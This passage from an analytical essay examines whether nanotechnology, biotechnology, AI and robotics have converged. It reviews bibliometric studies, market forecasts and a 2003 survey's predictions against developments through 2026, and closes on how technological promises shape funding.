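Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) seems at first to clearly support Nordmann. In *Against nanoethics*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, the slide from "if" to "then" begins with the words "if MNT is possible". Grey goo clearly captured the imagination. Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* explains that replicators built of diamond would need carbon, which they could get from sugar, wood or people. While the public heard about grey goo, companies were selling untested particles.

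But the people who studied grey goo closely, such as Freitas, Phoenix and Drexler, also did the most to reduce concern about it. Their work took only a handful of researchers and cost almost nothing. Roache's principle justifies that work, and Nordmann's complaint is fair against the much larger public argument that did not draw on it. It is also unclear how much attention grey goo took away from nanoparticles, since some people may have heard of them only because they had been reading about goo.

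On AI, Nordmann criticized a 2006 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that might be false, so people should also consider that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of treating a lack of certainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely, and called the prospect of such machines "incredible".

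This was unfair to Bostrom, who had claimed only that nobody was entitled to rule the possibility out. It has also become less convincing. AI systems now hold fluent conversations, write software and prove new theorems, and more than twenty years remain before Bostrom's date. People still disagree about what "human-level" means, but few would call the possibility incredible. Nordmann also gave the legal responsibility of machines as an example of a premature question. Punishing a machine still seems fanciful, but courts and companies do need to know who is responsible for a program that acts on its own.

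One success doesn't vindicate speculation in general. Immortality and molecular factories were on the same list, and neither has arrived. A true conclusion also doesn't make a weak argument for it any stronger. But the AI case shows that Nordmann was also making a forecast when he used the word "incredible", and he offered much less evidence for it than he demanded from others.

Nordmann's practical test was to look for the visions behind research that someone was actually funding. It would have helped, but only after a delay, because few funded projects aimed at human-level AI in 2007. DeepMind was founded with that aim in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, which would have given even a strict follower of Nordmann a reason to pay attention. Most of the public could reasonably have waited until then, but specialists who waited would have started at the same time as the companies, which moved fast.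 As with grey goo, the sensible policy in 2007 was to have a few people work on the problem early while everyone else dealt with particles and surveillance.

### Can a label create what it describes?

Defenders of umbrella terms can admit that "nanotechnology" and "convergence" are labels for raising money and still think they are worthwhile. In Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer*, the materials researcher Sharon Glotzer says that the United States needs its nanotechnology initiative to show that the field is important enough for "sustained funding in over the long term". She thinks scientists learn from that assurance where to bring their best ideas. A young chemist who expects the money to last may learn some biology or move to a shared laboratory, but would be foolish to do so for a two-year grant.

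The critics partly agree. Nordmann's report says that converging research begins only once someone has set a goal and provided support, which is Glotzer's argument with the goal added as a condition. *Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies* (Berloznik, Casert and colleagues, 2006), a study for the European Parliament, traces many visions of the future to an "endless search for subsidies and new research markets". It also predicts that policymakers' interest will lead to more work across the four fields.

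Whether a label has had this effect depends on the conditions funders set for their grants. If a funder accepts any project with the right keyword, researchers will change only the titles of their papers. If it requires chemists and computer scientists to apply together, researchers should start to publish with new partners and cite unfamiliar journals after the programme begins, and should do so more than colleagues in similar fields without such a programme.

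## Have the fields converged?

The National Science Foundation tried a condition of this kind. From 2001, its Nanoscale Interdisciplinary Research Teams programme required each project to have at least three co-principal investigators, according to Porter and Youtie (2009) in *How interdisciplinary is nanotechnology?* That requirement alone doesn't ensure that the investigators come from different disciplines. Several groups have looked for signs of convergence in papers and patents and reached different answers, largely because they counted different things.

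### How to measure convergence

Most studies measure convergence by counting one or more of four things: keywords that two fields share, citations from one field's papers to the other's, papers that people from both fields write together, and patents that fall into two technical classes. Each measure can mislead. "Network" is a keyword in both AI and polymer chemistry, but with different meanings. A citation may be only a courtesy in an introduction. Co-authorship counts miss the physicist who has learned biology, and patent classes are designed to help people search for inventions, not to describe how a team worked.

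Raw counts of shared items also grow as the fields grow. A common correction is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of items two fields share by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose one field uses 400 keywords and another 300, with 70 in common. Together they have 400 + 300 − 70 = 630 distinct keywords, so the overlap is 70/630, or 0.11. Some years later the fields use 800 and 600 keywords, with 160 in common. The number of shared keywords has more than doubled, but the overlap has risen only slightly, to 160/1,240, or 0.13.

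Coenen reported in 2008 that the number of publications in areas where the NBIC fields overlap had clearly increased over ten years. Growth in the fields would produce such an increase even if they had moved no closer together.

Researchers also have to decide which papers belong to a field. Rotolo, Rafols and colleagues (2014), in *Scientometric Mapping as a Strategic Intelligence Tool*, point out that the vocabulary of an emerging technology is still changing. In their case studies they searched only the titles of papers, because searching abstracts brings in many papers that use a term in passing, but they missed some relevant work as a result. Porter and Youtie built their collection mainly from words beginning with "nano", so it could leave out a paper about very small transistors that didn't use the prefix.

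### One field or many?

Early results favoured convergence. Meyer and Persson (1998), in *Nanotechnology – Interdisciplinarity, Patterns of Collaboration and Differences in Application*, combined publication and patent data and found that the share of papers crossing disciplinary boundaries was "exceptionally high". But six years later, according to Porter and Youtie, Joachim Schummer compared co-authorship patterns in 600 papers from nanotechnology journals with those in traditional disciplines. He found nothing distinctive, and concluded that nanotechnology was a collection of disconnected fields, each within a single discipline.

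In *How cross-disciplinary is bionanotechnology?*, Rafols and Meyer (2007) studied five research projects on molecular motors, the proteins that produce movement in cells. The projects consistently drew on knowledge and instruments from several disciplines, but the mix of researchers' backgrounds was narrower and varied more from project to project. Scientists can evidently borrow from another field without recruiting anyone from it, and counting co-authors would not reveal that borrowing.

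Milojević (2012), in *Multidisciplinary Cognitive Content of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, used a much larger collection, 287,106 articles from 1981 to 2004. About 85 per cent of the research was multidisciplinary by this study's measure, but only 5 per cent of the articles appeared in journals devoted to nanotechnology alone. Researchers mostly kept publishing in the journals of older disciplines, which suggests they had not left those disciplines for a new one.

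Porter and Youtie collected about 508,000 papers from 1991 to mid-2008 and gave samples of them an "integration score", based on the subject categories of the journals that each paper cites:

*I* = 1 − Σ *pᵢ pⱼ sᵢⱼ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of a paper's references that fall in category *i*, and *sᵢⱼ* is the similarity of categories *i* and *j*, measured by how often other papers cite them together. A paper that cites only one category scores 0. One that divides its references equally between two categories scores 0.5 if the categories are unrelated, but only 0.1 if their similarity is 0.8. Citing a neighbouring branch of physics therefore raises a physics paper's score only slightly.

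Nanotechnology papers averaged 0.64 in 2008, and their scores had been rising. But scores were rising elsewhere too. Porter and Youtie compared nanotechnology papers with all papers in atomic, molecular and chemical physics. Between 1995 and 2005, scores in that category rose from 0.56 to 0.61 for nanotechnology papers and from 0.56 to 0.60 for all papers. Maps of the disciplines in which nanotechnology papers appeared also looked much the same in 1991 and 2005.

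This comparison challenges the NBIC claim more than Schummer's result does. Nanotechnology draws on many disciplines, but the comparison shows that, in at least one branch of physics, it did so hardly more than the research around it. If most of science was becoming more interdisciplinary, neither the unity of nature at the nanoscale nor a special programme is needed to explain the trend.

### Inside companies

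A field can look mixed simply because it contains many kinds of specialist. In *Diversification and hybridization in firm knowledge bases in nanotechnologies*, Avenel, Favier and colleagues (2007) tested this within companies, using data on 1,271 firms that published nanotechnology papers between 1993 and 2003 and about 4,000 nanotechnology patents from the same years.

Avenel and colleagues measured each firm's diversity as 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of its work in each technical field. A firm with ten patents, five in chemistry and five in electronics, has a diversity of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. A firm with a single patent that belongs to both fields also scores 0.5. They call the first pattern juxtaposition and the second hybridisation, and only hybridisation combines the fields in the same invention. To distinguish the two patterns, they counted the fields per patent, which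 is one for the first firm and two for the second.

Patents covered 2.08 fields on average. Large firms tended to diversify by running separate projects in separate fields, while some small firms had patents that each combined several fields. Avenel and colleagues concluded that the fields were converging and that small firms might be better at exploiting the convergence.

The contrast between large and small firms is partly a result of arithmetic. At least half of the firms with patents had only one, and a firm with one patent can't be diverse unless that patent covers several fields. Averages based on one or two patents also vary more than averages based on fifty, so the most extreme scores will usually belong to small firms. It is also unclear whether 2.08 is high, because there is no figure for ordinary patents. The same team was less positive in a related paper, writing that the firm's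 knowledge base was "not the locus of the convergence as expected" (abstract quoted in Nova, *Challenging the NBIC convergence?*).

The link between laboratory science and invention was also weak. In *Patent Citation Analysis in a Novel Field of Technology*, Meyer found few citations from nanotechnology patents to nanotechnology papers and described the two as "mostly separated spheres", although they were relatively well connected compared with other fields.

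### Which fields are close

Porter and Youtie also recorded which groups of disciplines the nanotechnology papers of early 2008 cited at least once. These figures cover the groups closest to the four NBIC fields:

| Nanotechnology papers in journals of | Number of papers | Cite materials science | Cite biomedical science | Cite computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science | 19,301 | 98% | 58% | 22% |
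| Biomedical science | 2,647 | 51% | 94% | 6% |
| Computer science | 872 | 89% | 36% | 75% |
| Cognitive science | 152 | 14% | 91% | 8% |

Citations run both ways between materials science, the core of nanotechnology, and biomedicine. Nanotechnology papers in computing nearly always cite materials science, but most materials papers don't cite computing at all. Cognitive science accounts for only 0.5 per cent of the 30,406 papers. Those few mostly cite medicine and biology, so they look more like brain research that used a nanoscale method than a union of nanotechnology with the study of thinking.

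One citation is an easy threshold to meet when the average paper has 34 references. About 24 per cent of the papers cited biochemistry and molecular biology, but that category received only 3.3 per cent of all the citations. The same caution applies to a Georgia Tech news release on a related mapping study. The release reports that 808 nanotechnology papers in electrical engineering cited journals from 138 subject categories. At 34 references each, those papers would cite more than 27,000 works, and a collection that large will include work from most fields of science.

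A study of Iran's research found a similar ranking using other methods. *Shared keywords and shared publication journals of converging technologies* (Jamali, Azadi-Ahmadabadi and Asadi, 2018) contains part of the study's data. The study compared each pair of NBIC fields by citations, authors, journals and keywords, using Iran's articles in international journals from 2001 to 2015. Nanotechnology was closest to biotechnology and information technology. The weakest pairs were information technology with biotechnology, and cognitive science with biotechnology. Among groups of three, nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology had the strongest ties.

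A panel of experts then sorted the shared keywords by type. Nanotechnology mainly shared materials with biotechnology. It shared tools and techniques with information technology, which suggests that one field was supplying the other rather than that the two were merging.

Differences in field size may affect the ranking because they limit Jaccard overlap. A field with 100 keywords can't overlap by more than 0.1 with one that has 1,000, even if all 100 are shared. *Subject diversity and distribution of Iranian scientific output in convergent technologies* found that biotechnology had the most articles in the same period, followed by nanotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Size could therefore explain some of cognitive science's distance from biotechnology, but it is a less convincing explanation for information technology's. The results also cover only one country, and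 because they treat the period as a whole, they can't show whether the fields were moving closer together.

None of these studies measured AI or robotics as a separate field. Porter and Youtie's computer science group is a poor substitute, since many of its 872 papers may be about electronics. The literature on convergence therefore contains a good deal about nanotechnology and biology but almost nothing about AI and robotics, two of the three technologies Arnall compared.

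### Cases instead of counts

The OECD's *Challenges and Opportunities for Innovation through Technology* (2014) examines particular cases and distinguishes "converging technologies", the umbrella term used in policy, from "technology convergence", which means specific fields combining in practice. Fields may combine in research, in manufacturing, or when a system such as healthcare adopts several technologies together.

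One of the OECD's cases is biophotonics, the study of how light interacts with living material. Physicists and engineers used to inert samples needed new techniques and instruments to study tissue that moves. This is better evidence of a merger than a shared keyword, because people rarely build new instruments unless their work requires them. Another case is synthetic biology, which aims to engineer living systems from standard parts. Its papers had spread from molecular biology into journals of engineering, mathematics and computer science, though the OECD still found no clearly defined community.

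The Human Brain Project was a ten-year European programme to model the brain. According to the OECD, one of its six planned platforms would connect artificial brain models to robots. This plan is evidence that a funder wanted to combine neuroscience, computing and robotics, but not that researchers succeeded in doing so.

The OECD chose its cases because convergence was visible in them, so they can't show how common it is. Its definition is also broad, since a combination need only "promise new or added value". The practical warnings are more useful. The OECD cautions that too much emphasis on the umbrella label may hold back convergence in research and product development. Combining fields can also require rights to many patents. The developers of Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop, had to acquire rights to more than 60.

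### The links today

The most important link between nanotechnology and AI is the shrinking of transistors, which is largely absent from the paper counts. Between 1991 and 2008, chipmakers took their transistors well below 100 nanometres. Over the same years, electrical engineering's share of nanotechnology papers fell from 9.8 per cent to 2.6 per cent, according to Porter and Youtie, although the number of such papers probably rose because the whole field grew so fast.

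AI now depends on those chips. In late 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its "2-nanometre" chips, whose transistors contain stacked sheets of silicon a few nanometres thick. The "2" is a product name, and neighbouring transistors are tens of nanometres apart. AI also helps to design chips. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs, found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit, and Google then included the change in a forthcoming AI chip.

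The link between chipmaking and AI is very strong in the first of the three senses of convergence, where one field supplies tools to another, but much weaker as a merger. People who train language models don't need to know how to print a circuit, and chip engineers can use an AI tool without doing AI research. The OECD gives next-generation chip lithography as an example of a field that developed within an existing discipline, using the same scientific principles and instruments.

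Automated materials laboratories come closer to combining all three technologies. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, where software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine learning interpreted X-ray measurements and helped choose the next attempt. The team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that many of the compounds identified as new were disordered versions of known ones.

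The dispute is about chemistry and doesn't undo the technical link, since the robots and software did work together. But it shows why a merger needs people who understand both sides, as an expert in crystals might have caught errors that the software missed. The A-Lab is also only loosely connected with nanotechnology, because a new crystalline powder may have no properties that depend on nanoscale size. Companies are still investing in the idea. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain.

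The case for convergence is strongest for AI and robotics. Engineers used to write separate programs for a robot's vision, planning and movement. Newer systems use a large model trained first on text and images and then on recordings of robots at work, so that the same network can interpret an instruction and produce the movements to carry it out. Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a model of this type, in March 2025. A month later the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. Researchers from both fields have also met annually at the Conference on Robot Learning since 2017.

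These were developers' demonstrations, and a factory arm that repeats one motion still needs no such model. Even so, AI and robotics now share methods, venues and people who work on both problems, which are signs of a merger rather than of one field supplying tools to the other. Arnall's decision to treat robotics as a branch of AI looks better now than it did in 2003.

Nanotechnology and robotics remain far apart, except that robots contain chips. In December 2025 researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented autonomous swimming robots measuring about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres. Even their shortest side is 500 times the usual 100-nanometre limit for nanotechnology.

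Common funding, the third sense of convergence, has returned under a different name. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up the Genesis Mission, which is to apply AI to government scientific data. He also ordered the department to review which of its laboratories could let AI direct robotic experiments. The order's priority fields include critical materials, biotechnology and semiconductors, but not nanotechnology.

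### What would count against convergence

AI is spreading into nearly every science, so a rise in papers that combine it with nanotechnology would prove little by itself. Suppose the share of nanotechnology papers that use machine learning rose from 2 to 20 per cent in a decade. If the share in geology rose as much, AI would have become a general tool, as statistics did long ago, and its tie to nanotechnology would not be distinctive. If the NBIC claim is right, the named fields should approach one another faster than they approach the rest of science. The claim would be wrong if their overlap, corrected for the growth of the fields, stayed flat or rose no faster than the overlap between unrelated fields.

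The direction of citation matters too. If nanotechnologists cite AI papers but AI researchers never cite nanotechnology, nanotechnology is using AI's tools rather than merging with it. In a merger, people who trained in one field should also start publishing in the other's journals and stay there.

Much of the data already exists. Web of Science, the index that most of these studies used, has separate subject categories for AI and robotics, so researchers could repeat Porter and Youtie's comparison for all three technologies from 2000 to the present. Data on whether the programmes made any difference is harder to get. Funders would have to release the names of applicants who narrowly missed a grant, so that researchers could compare their later publications with those of applicants who narrowly won one.

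## How the 2003 forecasts turned out

Few people who predicted convergence said when it would happen or how to tell if it had. Arnall's survey is easier to check because many of its forecasts have dates. Some forecasts are his own and others come from governments, companies and scientists, often with a warning. He called the market figures, for instance, "necessarily highly speculative".

| Forecast in 2003 | Whose forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
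|---|---|---|---|
| No radical nanotechnology within 15 years, unless a series of breakthroughs occurs | Author's own | No such breakthroughs | Right |
| "We will not see full AI in our lives" | Author's own | AI matches specialists at much computer-based work, but not at physical work | Open, and looks wrong |
| AI will go on struggling for funds | Author's own | True for some years, then the reverse | Wrong |
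| Machine translation matures in 10 to 15 years | Author's own (no source given) | In everyday use, and much improved from 2016 | Right |
| Nanotechnology market above $100 billion by 2005 | UK trade department | $158 billion in 2004 on a broad count, $30 billion in 2005 on a narrow one | Depends on the count |
| Nanotechnology market of $1 trillion by 2015 | US National Science Foundation | Over $1 trillion in 2013 on a broad count | Right on the broad count only |
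| Economic self-assembly around 2015 | A campaigning scientist | Works for some medicines and materials | Partly right |
| General assembler more than 25 years off | Prevailing opinion | None exists | Almost certainly right |
| Space elevator in 15 years | A science magazine | None exists | Wrong |
| Unmanned combat aircraft from 2008 | US Department of Defense | Remotely piloted drones in service, autonomous jets still prototypes in 2025 | Wrong on autonomy |
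| Dexterous robot hands in 30 to 40 years | Rodney Brooks | Not due until 2033 at the earliest | Open |

Adding up the verdicts would be misleading. Arnall attached no probabilities to his forecasts, so nobody can check whether his confidence matched how often he was right. Some of the forecasts are also too vague to judge, because it is unclear, for example, when a technology counts as mature. In three of his own four forecasts, Arnall predicted little change, and a forecaster who always does that can be right for years and then miss the change that matters most. Eleven forecasts from a single document also can't show how good the experts of 2003 were at forecasting. But Arnall explained his reasoning, so readers can check which of his reasons held up.

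### What counts as the nanotechnology market

Nanotechnology revenue either passed the forecast $100 billion one year early or fell 70 per cent short, depending on which products are counted. The consultancy Lux Research estimated worldwide revenue of $158 billion in 2004, according to the National Academies, but 92 per cent of this came from established products that happen to have nanoscale features, such as high-strength alloys and computer chips. New kinds of nanotechnology accounted for less than $13 billion. The Academies' committee could not verify the basis of these estimates. For 2005, Lux put revenue from new kinds of nanotechnology at just over $30 billion, according to *Nano World* (2006).

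The National Science Foundation (NSF) made the trillion-dollar forecast in 2001. In 2014 Lab Manager published an NSF notice that revenue from "nano-enabled" products had grown from $339 billion in 2010 to $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013, two years earlier than forecast. NSF had partly funded the study that produced these figures.

These totals include the full price of every product with a nanoscale ingredient. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* gives an example from another consultancy, Cientifica, in which a drug costing $100 a dose contains 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial. Counting the full $100 makes the market look a thousand times larger. Lux similarly counted the full price of a Chevrolet Impala because one of its components contained nanoparticles. It valued the nanomaterials alone at only $413 million in 2005.

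Revenue roughly tripled between 2010 and 2013, probably in large part because the total includes the full price of products that contain nanomaterials. A car maker that switches to a coating with nanoparticles adds the price of all its cars to the total at once. Including semiconductors also raises the total. Cientifica's forecast for 2015 was $1.5 trillion without them and $2.95 trillion with them.

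Counting only the ingredient would understate nanotechnology's contribution, because a cheap ingredient can be what makes a product work. A better measure is how much more people pay for the improved product. *Nano World* reported that Lux found nanotechnology products cost on average 11 per cent more than comparable ones. If that premium still applied in 2013, nanotechnology added about $100 billion to the value of the trillion dollars' worth of goods, a tenth of the headline figure.

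The forecasts for the years in between were poor by any count. Arnall reproduced a British government table that put the market at £500 billion in 2008, or more than $800 billion at the table's own exchange rate. Lux's regional figures for 2007, reported by the American Ceramic Society, add up to about $146 billion. Roco (2011), in *The long view of nanotechnology development*, put the market at about $250 billion in 2009. The British table also shows the market shrinking from £700 billion in 2010 to over £600 billion in the following years, presumably because its compilers combined forecasts from different sources.

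The trillion-dollar figure remained popular despite all this. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) described it as still the standard justification for almost any nanotechnology funding request.

### Nanotechnology without the machines

Arnall was right to be cautious about the technology itself. He reported a claim by enthusiasts that the first big breakthrough towards an assembler might come as early as 2007, but he did not endorse it. No breakthrough came that year, and nobody has built a general assembler since.

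The proposed space elevator was a carbon nanotube cable reaching into orbit. Arnall quoted a magazine's suggestion that it might exist in 15 years, and a warning from Harry Kroto, who shared the Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, that very strong nanotube materials would take "a long, long time". Kroto was right. In 2013 researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing grew nanotubes about half a metre long, but the cable would have to be at least 36,000 kilometres long.

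Arnall also passed on a warning that companies were building more nanotube factories than the market could support. In 2006 the National Academies cited an estimate that nanotube makers were using at most half their capacity.

Self-assembly became economic for some products around the expected time, but it did not replace older manufacturing methods. The lipid nanoparticles that carry the active ingredient in mRNA vaccines form by themselves when manufacturers mix the components, and companies have produced billions of doses since 2020. Chipmakers have experimented with polymers that arrange themselves into patterns, but they still print their circuits with light.

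Arnall expected nanotechnology to become commonplace gradually, over 30 to 50 years. Tim Harper, an analyst Arnall quoted in 2003 on the "arms race" in government funding, has since given a similar account in *Twenty Years Watching Emerging Technologies*. He writes that nanotechnology mostly ended up as an ingredient or a process improvement in other companies' products, and so became "commercially important and publicly invisible".

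### AI in late 2026

Arnall treated Alan Turing's test as the standard one for strong AI. A machine passes if it can convince a knowledgeable observer that it is human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to play a character, for the human 73 per cent of the time. The judges were students and paid online participants, so a sceptic could ask for longer conversations and judges with more expertise.

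FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, is a tougher test. According to Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI solved 40 per cent of them by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. That month AI also appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

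AI can now also work by itself for longer. The evaluation organisation METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In April 2026 the best models reached an 80 per cent success rate on three-hour tasks.

AI has even caught up with people in forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI programs. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, too little to be statistically significant, whereas a year earlier they had won by about 20. Alexander (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026) judges that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well AI can answer conditional questions, such as how the result would affect the stock market.

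Arnall defines strong AI as AI that can achieve goals in the world as well as people do. If that includes plumbing and nursing, his forecast has not failed yet. But it covers the lifetimes of people alive in 2003, many of whom have decades left, and AI has already done things he thought would take a long series of conceptual breakthroughs.

Arnall's forecast about money failed much more clearly. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a single investment of $40 billion, about 18 times what all the governments in his survey spent on nanotechnology in 2002. Todd reports that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. Arnall had also written that no industry had found a strong motive to develop strong AI, and that scientists and business people were unlikely to grow closer. Since then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both set out to develop strong AI as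 a business.

### Aircraft and hands

Robots have advanced more slowly. The unmanned combat aircraft in Arnall's survey was Boeing's X-45, meant to fly dangerous missions largely by itself. A prototype hit a target with a guided bomb in a 2004 test, but the Pentagon ended the programme in 2006. The armed drones that did enter service, such as the Reaper in 2007, had human pilots on the ground. Two American companies flew prototypes of more autonomous jets in 2025. The Pentagon was roughly right about when unmanned aircraft would fight, but much too early in expecting them to fly their missions without a human pilot.

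Brooks's forecast for robot hands, which Arnall adopted, still looks reasonable. In 2019 OpenAI taught a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube with its fingers, but on the hardest scrambles it finished only 20 per cent of the time. The robots that Physical Intelligence showed tidying homes in 2025 used simple two-part grippers. That year Brooks argued that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by learning from videos of people, because videos contain no information about touch, which human hands depend on.

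Harper also thinks touch is important, and doubts that an impressive demonstration shows a robot is ready for work. He wants to know how often the robot needs help, what it costs to maintain and who is liable when it fails. This is the opinion of someone who watched many nanotechnology companies disappoint, not a measurement of what robots can do. But it fits the evidence that no robot has hands as versatile as a person's, even though machines can now settle questions that defeated generations of mathematicians.

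### Why the survey was more wrong about AI

Arnall's most confident forecast, that human-level artificial intelligence was more than a lifetime away, looks like his worst. He saw "no obvious way of getting" there from the brittle programs of 2003. He wrote that it would take many conceptual breakthroughs and that "this kind of thinking is very difficult to timetable". But if nobody can timetable breakthroughs, he couldn't know that they were more than a lifetime away. He reasoned similarly but more carefully about nanotechnology, limiting the forecast to 15 years and making an exception for breakthroughs.

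He also took AI's past disappointments as a guide to its future. Researchers had promised too much in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, so he expected investors to remain wary and progress to remain slow. That record was good evidence against the methods researchers had tried on the computers they had, but much weaker evidence about other methods on computers thousands of times as powerful.

Arnall relied heavily on what most researchers believed. He dismissed Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics who warned of a robot takeover, partly because Warwick's views were far from the majority's. Relying on the majority worked well for nanotechnology, so trusting experts can't be the whole explanation. The two groups of experts also had different kinds of evidence. Chemists could name particular obstacles to an assembler, such as how it would control each reaction. AI researchers knew mainly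 that earlier attempts had failed, and they doubted human-level AI partly because they had stopped working on it, many of them moving to practical applications where they could get results and funding.

Arnall's survey has one short section on neural networks. He understood their appeal, which was that they learn from examples and so can go beyond what the programmer knows. But he thought ordinary computers limited them, because those computers carried out one instruction at a time, while a neural network needs many calculations at once.

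This obstacle disappeared in a way his sources had not expected. He reproduced a chip industry forecast that processors would speed up from 1.7 billion cycles a second in 2001 to 13.5 billion in 2014. They levelled off at around 4 billion because faster chips ran too hot. But transistors kept shrinking, and chipmakers used the extra ones to do more calculations in parallel. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two graphics processors made for video games. The network's error rate in a major image recognition contest was 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry.

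Arnall also cited a complaint by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that software hardly improves as hardware gets better. The complaint is fair for programs that people write by hand, but a neural network can improve with more data and computing power even if nobody writes new rules for it. An excerpt from a book by Robert Wright in Fortune (2026) describes how this happened with language. Wright had gathered in 1983 that programmers would have to build the connection between words and meanings into a machine. Today's language models start with nothing like a dictionary and work out a system for representing meaning as they learn to predict the next word. In a 2018 lecture, Hinton said that it worked better to begin with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever".

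Neural networks, which Arnall had treated as a sideline, also explain how he could be right about translation and wrong about AI in general. He thought computers were nowhere near extracting meaning from language, yet he expected automatic translation to mature between 2013 and 2018. Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and the quality rose sharply.

### What the survey got right about AI

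Arnall predicted the social effects of AI more accurately than its abilities. His main example of surveillance was Total Information Awareness, the Pentagon's record-searching programme. Congress stopped its funding in September 2003, two months after the survey appeared, but some of the research continued at the National Security Agency, which is consistent with Arnall's view that public debate would have little effect on the military. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency had been collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Face recognition, which Arnall listed among the programme's projects, is now a routine police tool in several countries.

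Arnall was also right that AI would enter people's lives without their noticing. For nearly twenty years it spread mainly through spam filters, search results and the ranking of posts on social media. A Gallup survey published in January 2025 found that 99 per cent of Americans had used a product with AI features in the previous week, and that nearly two-thirds didn't realise it. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made some AI very noticeable, but the embedded AI that worried Arnall is still easy to miss.

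### Did memories of hype mislead forecasters?

Arnall wrote after two rounds of excitement and disappointment in AI, and people who remember hype may overcorrect. Todd's October 2026 review gives some more recent evidence. He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

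The biggest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054, some 28 years after AI appears to have done it. Todd gave it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

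Suspicion of hype seems to have played a part, judging by Marcus's reaction and by the many readers who accused Todd in 2025 of believing company leaders too readily. But Todd attributes his own errors to two mistakes that someone unaware of past AI winters could also make. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A score that has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent is likely to go from 10 to 20 per cent with the same amount of progress, not from 10 to 12.

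Some caution was justified, too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in their own scenario of very fast progress, an estimate they later revised to about 75 per cent. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Listeners were right to discount such claims, but many discounted them far too heavily. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

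Eighteen months is a short test, and the forecasts in it are closely related. A single unexpected acceleration would make people wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once, so their many errors may mostly reflect a single mistake. Todd and the others also had regular measurements of how fast AI was improving, and Arnall had no such trend to work from in 2003. Arnall therefore had good reason to say that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive, but not to rule it out within a lifetime.

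## What comparisons do to public expectations

A forecast can influence events even if it proves wrong. For years, researchers used the forecast of a trillion-dollar nanotechnology market to justify funding requests. Macnaghten notes in *Researching Technoscientific Concerns In-the-Making* that by 2008 the consultancy Lux Research was predicting a market of more than $4 trillion by 2015.

Sociologists of technology call a public statement about the future an expectation if it influences what people do now. Comparisons produce many expectations. Someone who has never heard of nanotechnology may have a firm opinion about genetically modified (GM) food, and can quickly form an opinion about nanotechnology if told that the two are alike.

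### How a promise becomes a requirement

In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) studied promises in a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements. A researcher might begin with a vague description of what a technology could do. If this persuades a manager or funder, the researcher gets money and some protection from people who want quick results. In return, the researcher has to specify what the technology will do, and is then expected to deliver it.

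Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe this as a cycle that can repeat many times. Each round may or may not bring the promise and the work closer together. Expectations can collapse suddenly and later grow again in the same form or a new one.

In 2003 the director of the US National Cancer Institute set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015, and the next year the institute announced a five-year nanotechnology programme worth $144 million. Hilary Sutcliffe, in her World Economic Forum article, uses the goal to show how exaggerated promises can damage trust in a technology. About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015. But funders may still be satisfied with research when a promise to the public is broken. The institute renewed the nanotechnology programme for the second time in 2015. By then the programme had narrower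 aims, such as better imaging and drug delivery, and the institute presumably judged it by those.

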